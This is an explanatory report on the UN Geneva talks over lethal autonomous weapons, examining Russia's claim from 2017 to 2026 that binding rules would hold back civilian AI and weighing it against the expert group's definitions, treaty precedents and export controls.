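# Russia's argument that rules on autonomous weapons would hold back civilian AI

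## What are the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and what rules are proposed?

Autonomous weapons can pick out and attack a target without a person stepping in. Governments have discussed them at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, and most states now want a treaty that would ban some of them and limit the rest. Russia opposes a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that states must follow if they join it. One reason it gives is that civilian robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) use the same technology as the weapons, so rules on the weapons could hold back peaceful work too.

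### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The treaty builds on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, under which attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before they strike.

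The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch describes the structure of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a 2025 briefing to diplomats in New York. A framework convention contains the general provisions, and five protocols each cover a particular type of weapon, such as incendiary weapons in Protocol III. A protocol, including any new one on autonomous weapons, binds only the states that join it. The CCW has 128 parties, including all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack.

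Those parties work by consensus, so they adopt nothing to which any one of them objects. This applies even to small matters. At the 2017 annual meeting, the parties went back to an earlier agenda because the chair could not get consensus on a revised one, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2017). One state can therefore stop a negotiation from opening. It can also shape a text without blocking anything, because delegations that want a result will often drop a phrase that another calls unacceptable. An agreed CCW text contains only what every party was willing to accept, which may be much less than most of them wanted.

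### From informal meetings to a draft text

Experts began meeting informally in 2014. In December 2016 the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which began work in 2017. Its official subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS).

In 2023 the parties gave the GGE its first three-year mandate, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording left open whether the elements would end up in a treaty, a political declaration or something else. The Group's chair under this mandate, In den Bosch, put forward a draft in 2024, which delegates called the "rolling text", and revised it as the sessions went on. He described it as his "best guess" at what a future instrument might contain, and arranged it in five "boxes": a characterization of LAWS, the application of IHL, prohibitions and regulations, further measures, and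 responsibility.

After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week, Robert in den Bosch presented it to diplomats preparing the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the five-yearly meeting at which the parties decide what to do next. According to an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Group recommended that the Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The report is not a treaty and creates no new obligations. The Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that it had to decide whether to start negotiations and whether their result should be binding.

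Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 130 states in favour of a legally binding instrument. It also counted 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority. The organisation is the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, whose director told Edwards that only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument, including the United States, Israel and Russia. These figures come from campaigners, but the opponents would be a small minority even if the figures were well off. Under the consensus rule, a small minority can still block an agreement.

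### What counts as an autonomous weapon

International law has no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Wyatt's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* calls this a major obstacle to any international response. According to In den Bosch's briefing, points of disagreement include whether the term should cover defensive systems that armed forces already own, what part a human operator has to play, and whether a weapon must be lethal to count. A broad definition would bring some existing weapons under any new rules, such as the guns on some warships that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically.

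The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for IHL, has long defined autonomous weapons by what they do rather than by their components. ICRC's *Expert Meeting*, its report on a gathering of specialists in March 2016, focuses on autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Under this kind of definition, a missile with fairly crude electronics would count if it chose its own target, while a drone with advanced AI would not count if a person chose each target and ordered each strike.

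Paragraph 25 of the GGE's report characterizes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that causes loss of life, without intervention by the person operating it. Software alone does not meet this description because the combination must include a weapon.

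The wording is still broad. Just before the report's adoption, the Chair stated for the record that the characterization depends on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose of its design. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he added that the Group had considered proposals based on function or purpose and had not adopted them. He also said that a particular enemy formation is a "specific group of targets" if personnel have identified it themselves, but that a system stays within the characterization if personnel name only a class of objects and the system chooses which ones to attack.

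A late change of wording may matter more for civilian technology. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in the 18 December 2025 version with which the 2026 sessions began, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components. The final report uses "operating together" instead. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station is not functionally integrated with it, but the two might well be "operating together". The Chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one and merely avoids terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts this.

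Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires parties that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Sari argues that, if paragraph 25 is read literally, sensors and data-processing systems that merely *may* feed into an attack could count as parts of a weapon and need such a review. He finds it unclear whether the Group intended this. His examples are military networks, so his argument alone does not bring commercial AI under the rules, but it does show that the characterization does not have clear limits.

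### Bans on some systems, limits on others

Most supporters want what diplomats call a two-tier approach. On 3 September 2026 the Swiss delegate described it as "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others".

The December 2025 text would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) that cannot comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), including inherently indiscriminate systems and systems whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. It sets conditions for all other LAWS, based on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under these conditions, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a system can carry out on its own. They should be able to deactivate it in time and ensure that it cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention,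 for instance through machine learning during an operation.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports negotiating on the Group's text but proposes two additions. The first is a ban on LAWS that target people, because the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. The second would limit other LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, since a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be back in ordinary use by the time the weapon strikes.

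The two-tier structure has some support even among states that resist a treaty. The United States told the GGE on 3 September that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework. States disagree more sharply about whether the rules should be binding, and about any requirement that goes beyond existing IHL. In March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

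### Which acts the rules would cover

Rules on weapons can cover only their use, or also their transfer, production and development. The dispute over civilian AI depends heavily on which of these activities the rules cover.

The December 2025 text deals mainly with use. The first three prohibitions in Box III ban any use of certain LAWS, or forbid attacks on civilians with any of them. The fourth paragraph covers steps before use. It says states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" any LAWS that armed forces could not use lawfully under IHL, except for the smallest number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some observers criticized that exception as a loophole at an online consultation in January.

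The text is less strict about development. It does not ban developing LAWS, but its prohibitions and requirements "must be taken into account in the design, development, and use of LAWS". Box IV adds that, before deployment and over a weapon's lifetime, states "should" conduct legal reviews on the Article 36 model, test the weapon in realistic simulations, and take steps to reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

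On 3 September, in the last week of talks, the Chair removed the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer from the draft report. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the automatic transcript of that day's session, he explained that some delegations, which he did not name, could not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He added that the paragraph's content might return in future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia would have liked the text to address the transfer of autonomous weapons and the risk of their diversion. After the report was adopted, Austria again complained of "important paragraphs deleted" but called the result a solid basis for negotiations.

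The legal reviews stayed in the report. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, listed the paragraph on them among those that use "must", and accepted it on the understanding that each state carries out reviews according to its own obligations. It also stated that nothing in the report should affect "legitimate research, development and industrial activities" or require states to share source code or training data.

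The ICRC's August proposal on weapons that target people covers an earlier stage than the deleted paragraph did, as it would make it illegal "to develop and use" them. The GGE's elements do not ban anti-personnel systems, but many supporters of a treaty want such a ban, so a future negotiation could well consider prohibiting their development.

The talks and the proposed rules bear on civilian AI because much of the technology is dual-use, meaning that it can serve civilian and military ends. For example, an image-recognition model can spot weeds in pictures from a farm drone's camera so that the drone can spray them. Retrained on pictures of armoured vehicles and connected to a munition, much the same software could guide an attack. It could also identify objects without being able to act on them. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office,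 describes computer vision of this kind, which points out notable objects to a human operator.

A ban on use would not affect farmers or software companies, because it applies to what armed forces do with a finished weapon. Rules on development or transfer apply earlier, when an engineer may be working on a model that could go into either a weapon or a civilian product. The effect on that engineer would depend on whether the rules cover only complete weapons or also their components.

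## What has Russia said about civilian AI, and did other states agree?

Russia raised the overlap between civilian and military technology three days before the GGE first met in November 2017, and has returned to it in papers and submissions up to 2026. In 2017 Russian diplomats wrote about everyone's freedom to benefit from new technology, but in 2026 they wrote mostly about developing countries' access to it. Other states agreed early on that the weapons talks should not hamper civilian work, and the CCW parties endorsed a principle to that effect in 2019. Many states that want a treaty have accepted this principle without accepting that new rules on weapons would hamper civilian work.

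### The first papers, 2017 and 2018

In its first paper, dated 10 November 2017, Russia wrote that the difficulty of separating civilian from military developments that use the same technologies was "still an essential obstacle in the discussion on LAWS". It added that the work should not restrict "the freedom to enjoy the benefits of autonomous technologies". Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations*, a news report from the week after the 2017 meeting, gives the paper's date and quotes its main passages. *Documents from the 2017 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), a list kept by the disarmament organisation Reaching Critical Will, gives its UN symbol as CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.8.

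Russia argued that diplomats would struggle to agree on what their rules cover if they could not tell military developments from civilian ones. It also argued that any rules they wrote despite this difficulty might deprive people of useful machines. Neither was Russia's main argument at the time. The paper, as quoted by Defense One, described the "main problem" as the lack of working examples of such weapons, which meant that any understanding of them was only approximate.

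Campaigners for a ban replied during the same session. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC, 2017), a group of academics and other experts, listed dual use first among three points raised in the discussions. It asked whether a prohibition on LAWS would inhibit innovation in useful autonomous systems and answered "clearly NO", because it was not seeking a ban on autonomous robots or functions in general, whether civilian or military.

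Five months later, Russia applied the concern to the definition of LAWS. *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), a paper for the GGE's April session, says in paragraph 7 that the elements of a definition should not "undermine the ongoing research in the field of peaceful robotics" and AI. Earlier, it warns against hasty decisions "cementing" technological advancement. Russia reasoned that attitudes to a technology can change as people gain experience with it. A definition written while people are still wary of autonomous machines might stay in force after they come to trust them.

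This claim is more modest than the one from 2017. If the problem is that a definition might cover peaceful research, negotiators can try to write a better one, such as one that covers only complete weapons, instead of giving up on rules.

Russia's other requirements in the same paper make that harder. It wanted the definition to describe the types of weapon that count as LAWS and also the "conditions for their production and testing as well as of their use". Weapons engineers and civilian engineers are most likely to be working with the same parts and software during production and testing. Russia also wanted the definition to allow for future kinds of LAWS. The more future technology a definition covers, the less certain researchers can be that it won't restrict peaceful work.

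### 2021: the concern next to a refusal to negotiate

Russia next raised the concern in September 2021, when the GGE was preparing its report for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference that December. In paragraph 5 of its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), Russia opposed developing a legally binding instrument within the GGE. It also opposed a moratorium on developing and using LAWS "and the technologies used to create them". In paragraph 6, it asked states to avoid hasty decisions that could hinder technological progress and to ensure that they did not compromise peaceful research in robotics and AI.

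A moratorium on the underlying technologies would affect civilian AI, because civilian companies also use some of them, such as image recognition and navigation software. Russia did not say who had proposed such a moratorium. ICRAC had expressly ruled one out in 2017, and the two-tier approach that most treaty supporters now favour covers weapons rather than the underlying technologies.

In the 2021 paper, Russia introduces its rejection of a treaty with the word "therefore", after three paragraphs arguing that existing law already applies to LAWS and is sufficient. It mentions peaceful research only afterwards, as a further caution, so the paper does not give the risk to civilian AI as the reason for refusing a treaty.

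In the same paper, Russia wrote that the GGE should limit its discussion to "fully autonomous military and dual-use systems", which fits poorly with its concern about civilian AI. A state whose main worry was civilian technology would probably have kept dual-use systems out of the discussion. Russia's wording arguably covers a self-driving truck that could carry either groceries or ammunition. Russia may have meant only systems that armed forces actually use, but it did not say so.

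In 2022 Russia submitted another working paper, on the application of international law. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compares it with other states' proposals.

### 2024 and 2025: a requirement for any definition

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution under which states sent the Secretary-General their views on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). In its 2024 reply, Russia listed five requirements for a working definition. The fourth is that the definition "should not be construed as limiting technological progress" and undermining peaceful research in robotics and AI. The fifth, which affects how far any rules would extend, is that the definition should not describe LAWS by their functions alone.

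Russia made the point as a general comment in 2018 and as an item on a formal list in 2024. The verb also changed, at least in the unofficial English translation. The 2018 paper was about how a definition might affect research, while the 2024 requirement is about how people might interpret the definition. Negotiators could perhaps meet the 2024 requirement with one sentence stating that nothing in the definition limits peaceful research.

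Russia also made the requirement easier to meet by no longer asking for the definition to describe the conditions of production and testing, only "certain important aspects of their use". This removed much of the conflict within its 2018 list.

Russia did, however, accept some control over the production of these systems. In the same submission, it wrote that developers and manufacturers bear responsibility under international law for their decisions to develop LAWS technologies, and it named "control over the production process of separate elements" as one way to keep LAWS under human control. Regulating separate elements could affect a civilian supplier more directly than a ban on using a finished weapon would. Russia's condition was that each state should choose its own forms of control, so it objected largely to international rules and much less to regulation itself.

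Russia did not raise the civilian argument every time it wrote about LAWS. In a paper to the CCW's annual meeting, the Russian Federation (2024) devoted one paragraph to the subject. In it, Russia supported further discussion in the GGE by consensus and said existing law does not need to be adapted, but did not mention peaceful research.

In 2025 the Secretary-General collected views on a wider subject, AI in the military domain. In its submission, Russia repeated its requirement on peaceful research in almost the same words, but applied it to any definition of "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies". Later that year, Russia referred delegates in the General Assembly's disarmament committee to this submission for its position.

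The concern is more convincing when applied to all military AI than to LAWS alone. Military AI includes many things that are not weapons, such as software that predicts when a truck will need repair, and an army's version may hardly differ from a haulage company's. A rule on all military AI could easily affect a company that sells to both, but few civilian companies make the systems that a rule on LAWS covers, which include a weapon and can engage targets. Russia used the same sentence for both subjects and did not discuss this difference.

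### June 2026: access for developing countries

Russia gave its fullest account of civilian technology outside the CCW, in a paper for informal UN consultations on military AI in June 2026. It wrote that AI technologies are "of neutral nature", so states should discuss how armed forces use AI rather than the technologies themselves. It added that legal rules should not slow technical progress or hinder developing countries' "equal access to AI".

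The point about neutrality does not count against rules that forbid certain uses of a weapon without limiting the technology in it. Such rules would fit Russia's description of what states should discuss. Russia gave a different reason for opposing them for now, saying that states do not yet share a "basic language" on military AI and so should not start discussing restrictions.

Access to technology is the newer theme, and Russia raised it several times in the paper. It asked for special attention to the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) and suggested talks on sharing knowledge and transferring technology. It wanted states to avoid "arbitrary international oversight or discriminatory export control mechanisms". It also attacked the idea of "responsible" military AI, which a group of mainly Western states has promoted at a series of summits.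 In Russia's view, those states would keep complete freedom of action while holding back technology in countries they consider "undesirable".

The harm Russia described also changed. In 2017 it warned that rules might keep the benefits of autonomous technology from humankind as a whole, but in 2026 it warned that some countries might use rules to keep the technology from others. They would do this through export controls and standards, which a treaty on the use of autonomous weapons would not necessarily contain. In 2021 Russia itself wrote that states should discuss export controls separately, in the bodies that deal with them.

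The new emphasis may also appeal to more governments. The campaigners count 130 states in favour of a treaty, about two thirds of the UN's members, so many of them must be developing countries. A warning about unequal access gives those governments their own reason to be wary of new rules. It is unclear whether the warning has changed any government's position, and Russia cited no example.

Russia also changed how it treated the line between civilian and military technology. In 2017 it called the difficulty of drawing this line an obstacle to the talks. It later proposed that states consider "a clear distinction between 'civil' and 'military' AI", and credited the idea to a report by the Secretary-General. The proposal is more constructive, because an agreed line would help to protect civilian work. But it could also delay talks on restrictions for years, because Russia wants states to agree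 on common terms first and found this question hard in 2017.

In the 2018 and 2021 papers, the two submissions and the June 2026 paper, Russia never names a civilian product, company or research programme that a proposed rule would harm, or identifies the clause that would cause the harm.

Russia made this argument less in the GGE itself in 2026. UNODA (2026) lists five working papers for that year's sessions, none of them Russian. When the Chair presented the revised draft report on 3 September, the Russian delegate called it "another step in the right direction" and did not mention civilian research, according to the United Nations transcript. The following week, Russia restated its position to the committee preparing the Review Conference. The delegate said that existing law applies, that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that LAWS have advantages under IHL, and that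 states should choose their own forms of human control, according to the United Nations transcript. He did not mention peaceful AI. Russia may have raised the argument in informal talks, where the delegations did some of their final bargaining.

### The peaceful-uses clause

The GGE first put the concern into an agreed text in 2017. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the Group noted the dual nature of intelligent autonomous technologies in its report that year. It concluded that its work should therefore not hamper progress in civilian research and development, or access to it and to the use of these technologies. The agreed wording included "access" nearly nine years before Russia made it a main theme.

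Russia may have influenced the wording of the clause, but the sources cited here do not show that it wrote the clause or was alone in wanting it. *In pursuit of the unizonk* (Acheson, 2017) reports that the Chair presented the first draft of the report on the fourth day of the meeting, six days after the date of the Russian paper. Defense One reported that the Chair, Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gil, echoed aspects of the Russian position in his comments and his own position paper, but it did not specify which ones. Digital Watch attributes the conclusion to the Group as a whole.

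The clause then became one of the Group's guiding principles, a short list that the CCW parties approved by consensus in 2019, as Russia noted in its 2025 submission. *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, an article in the Indian magazine *Seminar*, summarises the principle as saying that policy measures under the CCW should not hamper the peaceful use of emerging technologies. The 2017 conclusion had applied to the Group's own work, and the principle extends this to any measures resulting from that work, which makes it more relevant to a future treaty.

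No party objected to the principle, including those that want a treaty. They had little reason to, because a supporter of a treaty can agree that negotiators should avoid the harm the principle describes while believing, as ICRAC did, that a well-drafted ban would cause none. Russia can fairly cite the clause as evidence that other states take the concern seriously, but not as evidence that they think rules on LAWS would hold back civilian AI.

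The clause does not appear in the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, the starting draft for the last year of talks. The closest wording is on legal reviews, under which states would voluntarily exchange their practices, bearing in mind national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". Russia had asked for much the same in 2024. This wording protects a company's trade secrets but not research.

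The elements in the final report of September 2026 probably do not contain the clause either. According to the United Nations transcript, the Chair did not mention adding it when he went through the main changes to the draft on 3 September. Nor did he mention the clause the following week when he summarised the agreed elements for the committee preparing the Review Conference. The 2019 principle presumably still stands, because the Group's mandate was to build on its earlier conclusions, but a negotiator who starts from the 2026 elements would have to add the clause.

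Under the consensus rule, Russia could have refused to accept the report without such a clause. Instead, according to the United Nations transcript of the preparatory committee, it welcomed the report and hoped that the Review Conference would endorse it. This suggests that Russia saw little danger to civilian AI in a non-binding text on LAWS.

### Other states with the same concern

Türkiye came closest to Russia's position in the final week, when it said that the report should not affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. According to the United Nations transcript, the Turkish delegate asked for the statement to appear on the Convention's official website, and the Chair agreed. Such a statement records how one state reads the report, but does not change the text or bind other states.

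Unlike Russia's wording, Türkiye's does not mention peaceful or civilian work, and "industrial activities" could just as well mean those of an arms manufacturer. Türkiye also shares Russia's opposition to a treaty. In the same statement, the delegate recalled Türkiye's "consistent position" that the Group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

Russia says that its position has wider support. In its June 2026 paper, it cites the Secretary-General's report on military AI for the view that states should not regulate too early, and for its own statement that restrictions must not impede legitimate innovation. It also says that other states, which it does not name, share its view of "responsible" AI as a way for leading countries to stay ahead.

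## Would rules on autonomous weapons reach civilian AI?

Russia has never set out its argument from start to finish, but its papers suggest four steps:

1. Civilian and military autonomous systems share the same technology.
2. No definition can therefore separate them.
3. Restrictions on the weapons would therefore fall on civilian research as well, or on some countries' access to civilian technology.
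4. States should therefore not adopt a legally binding instrument.

If one step fails, the argument no longer rules out a treaty, though it may still be a useful warning about how to write one.

### Do civilian and military systems share technology?

The concern is older than Russia's first paper. In *Mapping the innovation ecosystem driving the advance of autonomy in weapon systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin (2016) noted that several delegations already worried about how a protocol on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) would affect civilian innovation. He examined whether the facts supported this worry.

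Boulanin divided research and development into three stages. Basic research adds to general knowledge, applied research looks for ways to solve a concrete problem, and experimental development turns the results into products. Work in the first two stages often can't be identified as civilian or military. For example, Google, Baidu and Facebook were building software to sort pictures on the web, much like what armed forces wanted for sorting through drone footage. Carmakers were trying to make vehicles recognise what pedestrians were doing, which resembled the military problems of targeting and surveillance.

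Civilian and military work usually separate during development, when engineers start to design for a particular customer. Armed forces tend to care more about performance and survivability, and civilian buyers about price and ease of use. Boulanin found that armed forces could rarely adopt commercial autonomous technology without substantially modifying it, partly because a battlefield is a much harder environment for a machine. He concluded that any controls should focus on development, when engineers create a weapon's capabilities. Controls on basic research would be hard to carry out and "could threaten civilian innovation".

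Russia was therefore right that civilian and military research overlap, but the study also suggested where negotiators could draw a line.

The study is now ten years old, and armed forces have since made more use of finished civilian products. The drones Ukraine used to attack Russian air bases in June 2025 ran on ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Office workers and students also use these companies' general-purpose AI models. These examples suggest that civilian and military products now separate later than they did in 2016, sometimes only when an army adds an explosive or connects a model to its own systems, although the contracts do not show that the models choose targets. This later separation makes the claim about shared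 technology the strongest part of Russia's argument.

### Can a definition separate them?

Defining autonomous weapons by their technology is a serious problem because civilian AI shares that technology. At the GGE's first session in 2017, Sweden warned that a technical definition would be problematic because the technology is dual-use, according to Acheson (2017) in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* Other kinds of definition may avoid the problem.

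A drone with a camera and a vision model that flies without an operator can do civilian or military work with the same aircraft, the same camera and most of the same software. A farmer can use it to find and spray weeds, and a delivery company can use it to find a customer's doorstep and lower a parcel. An army can fit it with a small bomb and use it to find and attack vehicles.

A component-based definition might cover any unmanned aircraft with software that recognises objects and steers towards them. This would include drones used by farmers and delivery companies, which is the result Russia warns about.

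The GGE's report characterizes autonomous weapons mainly by their function, and its characterization requires a weapon. The farmer and the delivery company have no weapon, so it does not cover their drones. It covers the army's drone unless personnel have already chosen the particular vehicle the drone will attack.

Several states valued this approach because it does not depend on particular technology. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, France wanted a characterization that was broad, technologically neutral and able to evolve. The United States asked for wording that makes clear the whole system, rather than its individual components, identifies and selects targets. On this reading, the vision model would not itself be a LAWS, even when it ran on an armed drone.

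In 2024 Russia defined a LAWS as a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means other than ordnance", intended for "combat and support missions without any involvement of the operator". Ordnance means munitions, such as bombs and missiles. The definition depends on what the machine is for and does not require a weapon.

The table shows how each definition would apply to the drone, assuming that no operator is involved and that the armed versions choose their own targets.

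| What the drone does | Component-based definition | GGE's characterization | Russia's 2024 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprays weeds on a farm | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Delivers parcels to homes | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Takes food to troops at the front | Covered | Not covered | Arguably covered, as a support mission |
| Bombs vehicles and flies back | Covered | Covered | Covered |
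| Crashes into a vehicle with a built-in warhead | Covered | Covered | Arguably not covered, as ordnance |

Russia's definition would protect the farmer just as well as the GGE's definition does. However, it might cover an unarmed drone that carries food but leave out a drone that chooses a vehicle and destroys it. In 2017 Russia said it was difficult to separate civilian from military developments, but its own definition separates them in the clearest cases.

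States have also agreed on a text that defines LAWS. The Dutch foreign minister announced in September 2026 that 128 countries had accepted it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The agreement is provisional, as Türkiye stressed when it called the characterization "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings", according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. Still, it would now be hard to argue that states cannot agree on a definition good enough to start from.

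### Why does Russia object to functional definitions?

Russia's objection is mostly about weapons it wants to keep. In paragraph 11 of its 2018 paper, Russia questioned defining LAWS only by the functions of identifying a target and giving the command to hit it. It wrote that this definition would include highly automated military systems that already exist. It opposed discussing drones in the talks for much the same reason. Paragraph 11 does not mention civilian research.

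Russia preferred to discuss future weapons with an "advanced" level of AI. That focus would be worse for civilian developers, because they share advanced AI with the armed forces. The GGE's characterization does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. It would cover a crude armed drone that picks its own targets but not a very capable farm drone.

Russia has also asked for a definition that allows for future kinds of LAWS. A functional definition can cover these without naming any technology, since a weapon that chooses its targets would count whatever software it ran on. A component-based definition would have to list parts that engineers have not invented yet, some of which would probably end up in civilian products. A functional definition would therefore better serve Russia's wishes both to cover future weapons and to protect peaceful research. Russia rejects only definitions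 that rely on functions alone, so it might accept one that combined functions with a military purpose. Such a definition would also exclude the farmer.

Dual-use systems are a harder point for Russia, because its 2021 paper would have brought them into the talks, possibly including the delivery drone. But Russia also said in that paper that existing dual-use systems with a high degree of autonomy should not face immediate restrictions. This could give some reassurance to a company already selling a drone, but not to one developing a new model.

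The GGE's characterization also has difficult cases, such as a delivery drone to which a customer attaches explosives. Because the characterization depends on what a system can do, the manufacturer's intentions would not exempt the armed drone, but an unarmed one should remain outside the characterization. During the final session, Ireland opposed adding a test of what a system is "designed to" do, calling it another loophole, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon of 31 August. Such a test would reassure the drone's manufacturer, but it would also let an arms company escape the rules by describing its product differently.

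It is less clear whether the rules would reach remote software. France told the Group that the components of a LAWS need not be in one place. If a vision model in a company's data centre identified targets for an armed drone, the company's service might be part of a LAWS. The company would have reason to check whether the rules applied to it, but it would also be supplying a weapon system. The characterization would not cover the same model when another customer used it to sort fruit.

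### How could restrictions reach civilian work?

Even rules that define the weapons well could affect civilian work indirectly, mainly through inspections, export controls, bans on development, and caution among companies and funders.

The ICRC's proposed ban on developing LAWS that target people is an example of the first route. Self-driving cars also need software that detects people. A carmaker could continue its work because the ban would apply only to LAWS, but the ban would be hard to enforce early in development, because an official looking at a model for detecting people could not tell whether it would end up in a car or a gun turret. Boulanin's advice to focus on late development deals with this problem, because by then engineers are connecting the model to a weapon.

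Inspections could be more intrusive, but the burden varies between agreements. Protocol IV of the CCW, adopted in 1995, bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not provide for inspections or restrict lasers for surgery or printing. According to Acheson, Algeria told the GGE in 2017 that this ban had not affected the civilian laser industry and that rules on autonomous weapons would not limit civilian AI either.

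The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because blinding lasers are a narrow category of weapon and autonomous software has a much wider range of uses. Protocol IV also uses the kind of design test that the GGE rejected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 places more demands on industry. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and it treats toxic chemicals and their ingredients as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. Thiodiglycol is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Ink manufacturers may use it, but governments must declare plants that handle it above certain quantities, and international inspectors may visit them. Member states may not trade it with states outside the convention. The convention therefore protects peaceful chemistry but makes some of it slower and more expensive.

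When Russia joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it accepted burdens on a civilian industry in return for a ban on weapons. The GGE on LAWS text of December 2025 would require much less. It included no requirements for declarations or inspections, and most of its rules covered how armed forces use weapons, so it is closer to the laser protocol than to the convention.

Russia's concern has some merit, because a future treaty could go further. A drone that an operator controls and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software, so inspectors might ask to see the code. Companies and some governments would resist this. Türkiye has stated that the GGE's report does not require anyone to share source code, which suggests that Russia is not the only country with this worry.

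Some effects on shared technology could be beneficial. According to the ICRC, the draft report of July 2026 required the operation of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Boulanin listed testing and validation among the problems that carmakers and armed forces both need to solve, so military spending to meet these requirements might help civilian engineers too.

Caution is the hardest effect to measure. A bank or university might drop a harmless project because it was unsure whether the rules applied, and the GGE's loose phrase "operating together" could encourage such caution. Some institutions are cautious without a treaty. According to Boulanin, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology allowed its researchers to take military funding only for basic and applied research. A clear treaty might reduce caution, because it would show funders what remained legal.

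### Would a treaty limit access to technology?

Russia has more recently warned that rules could deny developing countries access to AI, partly through export controls. States already restrict such exports without a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement in 1996, and 42 states now use it to coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The same year, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States, the European Union and others restricted sales of semiconductors and other electronics to Russia.

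Governments imposed these restrictions under their own laws, so blocking a treaty would not remove them. A treaty that banned transfers of LAWS might lead export officials to look more closely at cameras, chips and autopilots that could be used in them, and an official who was unsure might refuse a harmless sale. However, the transfer rule that the Chair removed in September covered only unlawful LAWS and did not list components. A treaty would probably have little further effect on civilian trade unless negotiators added such a list.

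The African parties to the CCW care about access, but they drew a different conclusion from Russia's. On 31 August Algeria, speaking for them, asked that any measures not constrain lawful access to technologies for "legitimate security and defence need". The request concerned military technology. In the same statement, the African Group called the GGE's elements a sufficient foundation for negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript. These states evidently thought they could protect their access within an instrument.

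### Would the remaining risk justify having no treaty?

Almost any treaty would leave some risk to civilian work. One response is to include a peaceful-uses clause, such as Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires parties to apply the convention in a way that avoids hampering their economic and technological development. A protocol on LAWS could be more specific by excluding unarmed systems and separate components, and by forbidding parties from citing the protocol as a reason to refuse civilian exports.

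Russia could reply that such clauses do not do enough. The Australia Group, a group of exporting states, has coordinated controls since 1985 on chemicals that could go into weapons. Iran and other developing countries have long complained that these controls conflict with Article XI, but the controls remain. Russia could add that any mistake in a treaty might last for decades, because under the consensus rule one state could block a correction even if civilian technology had changed completely.

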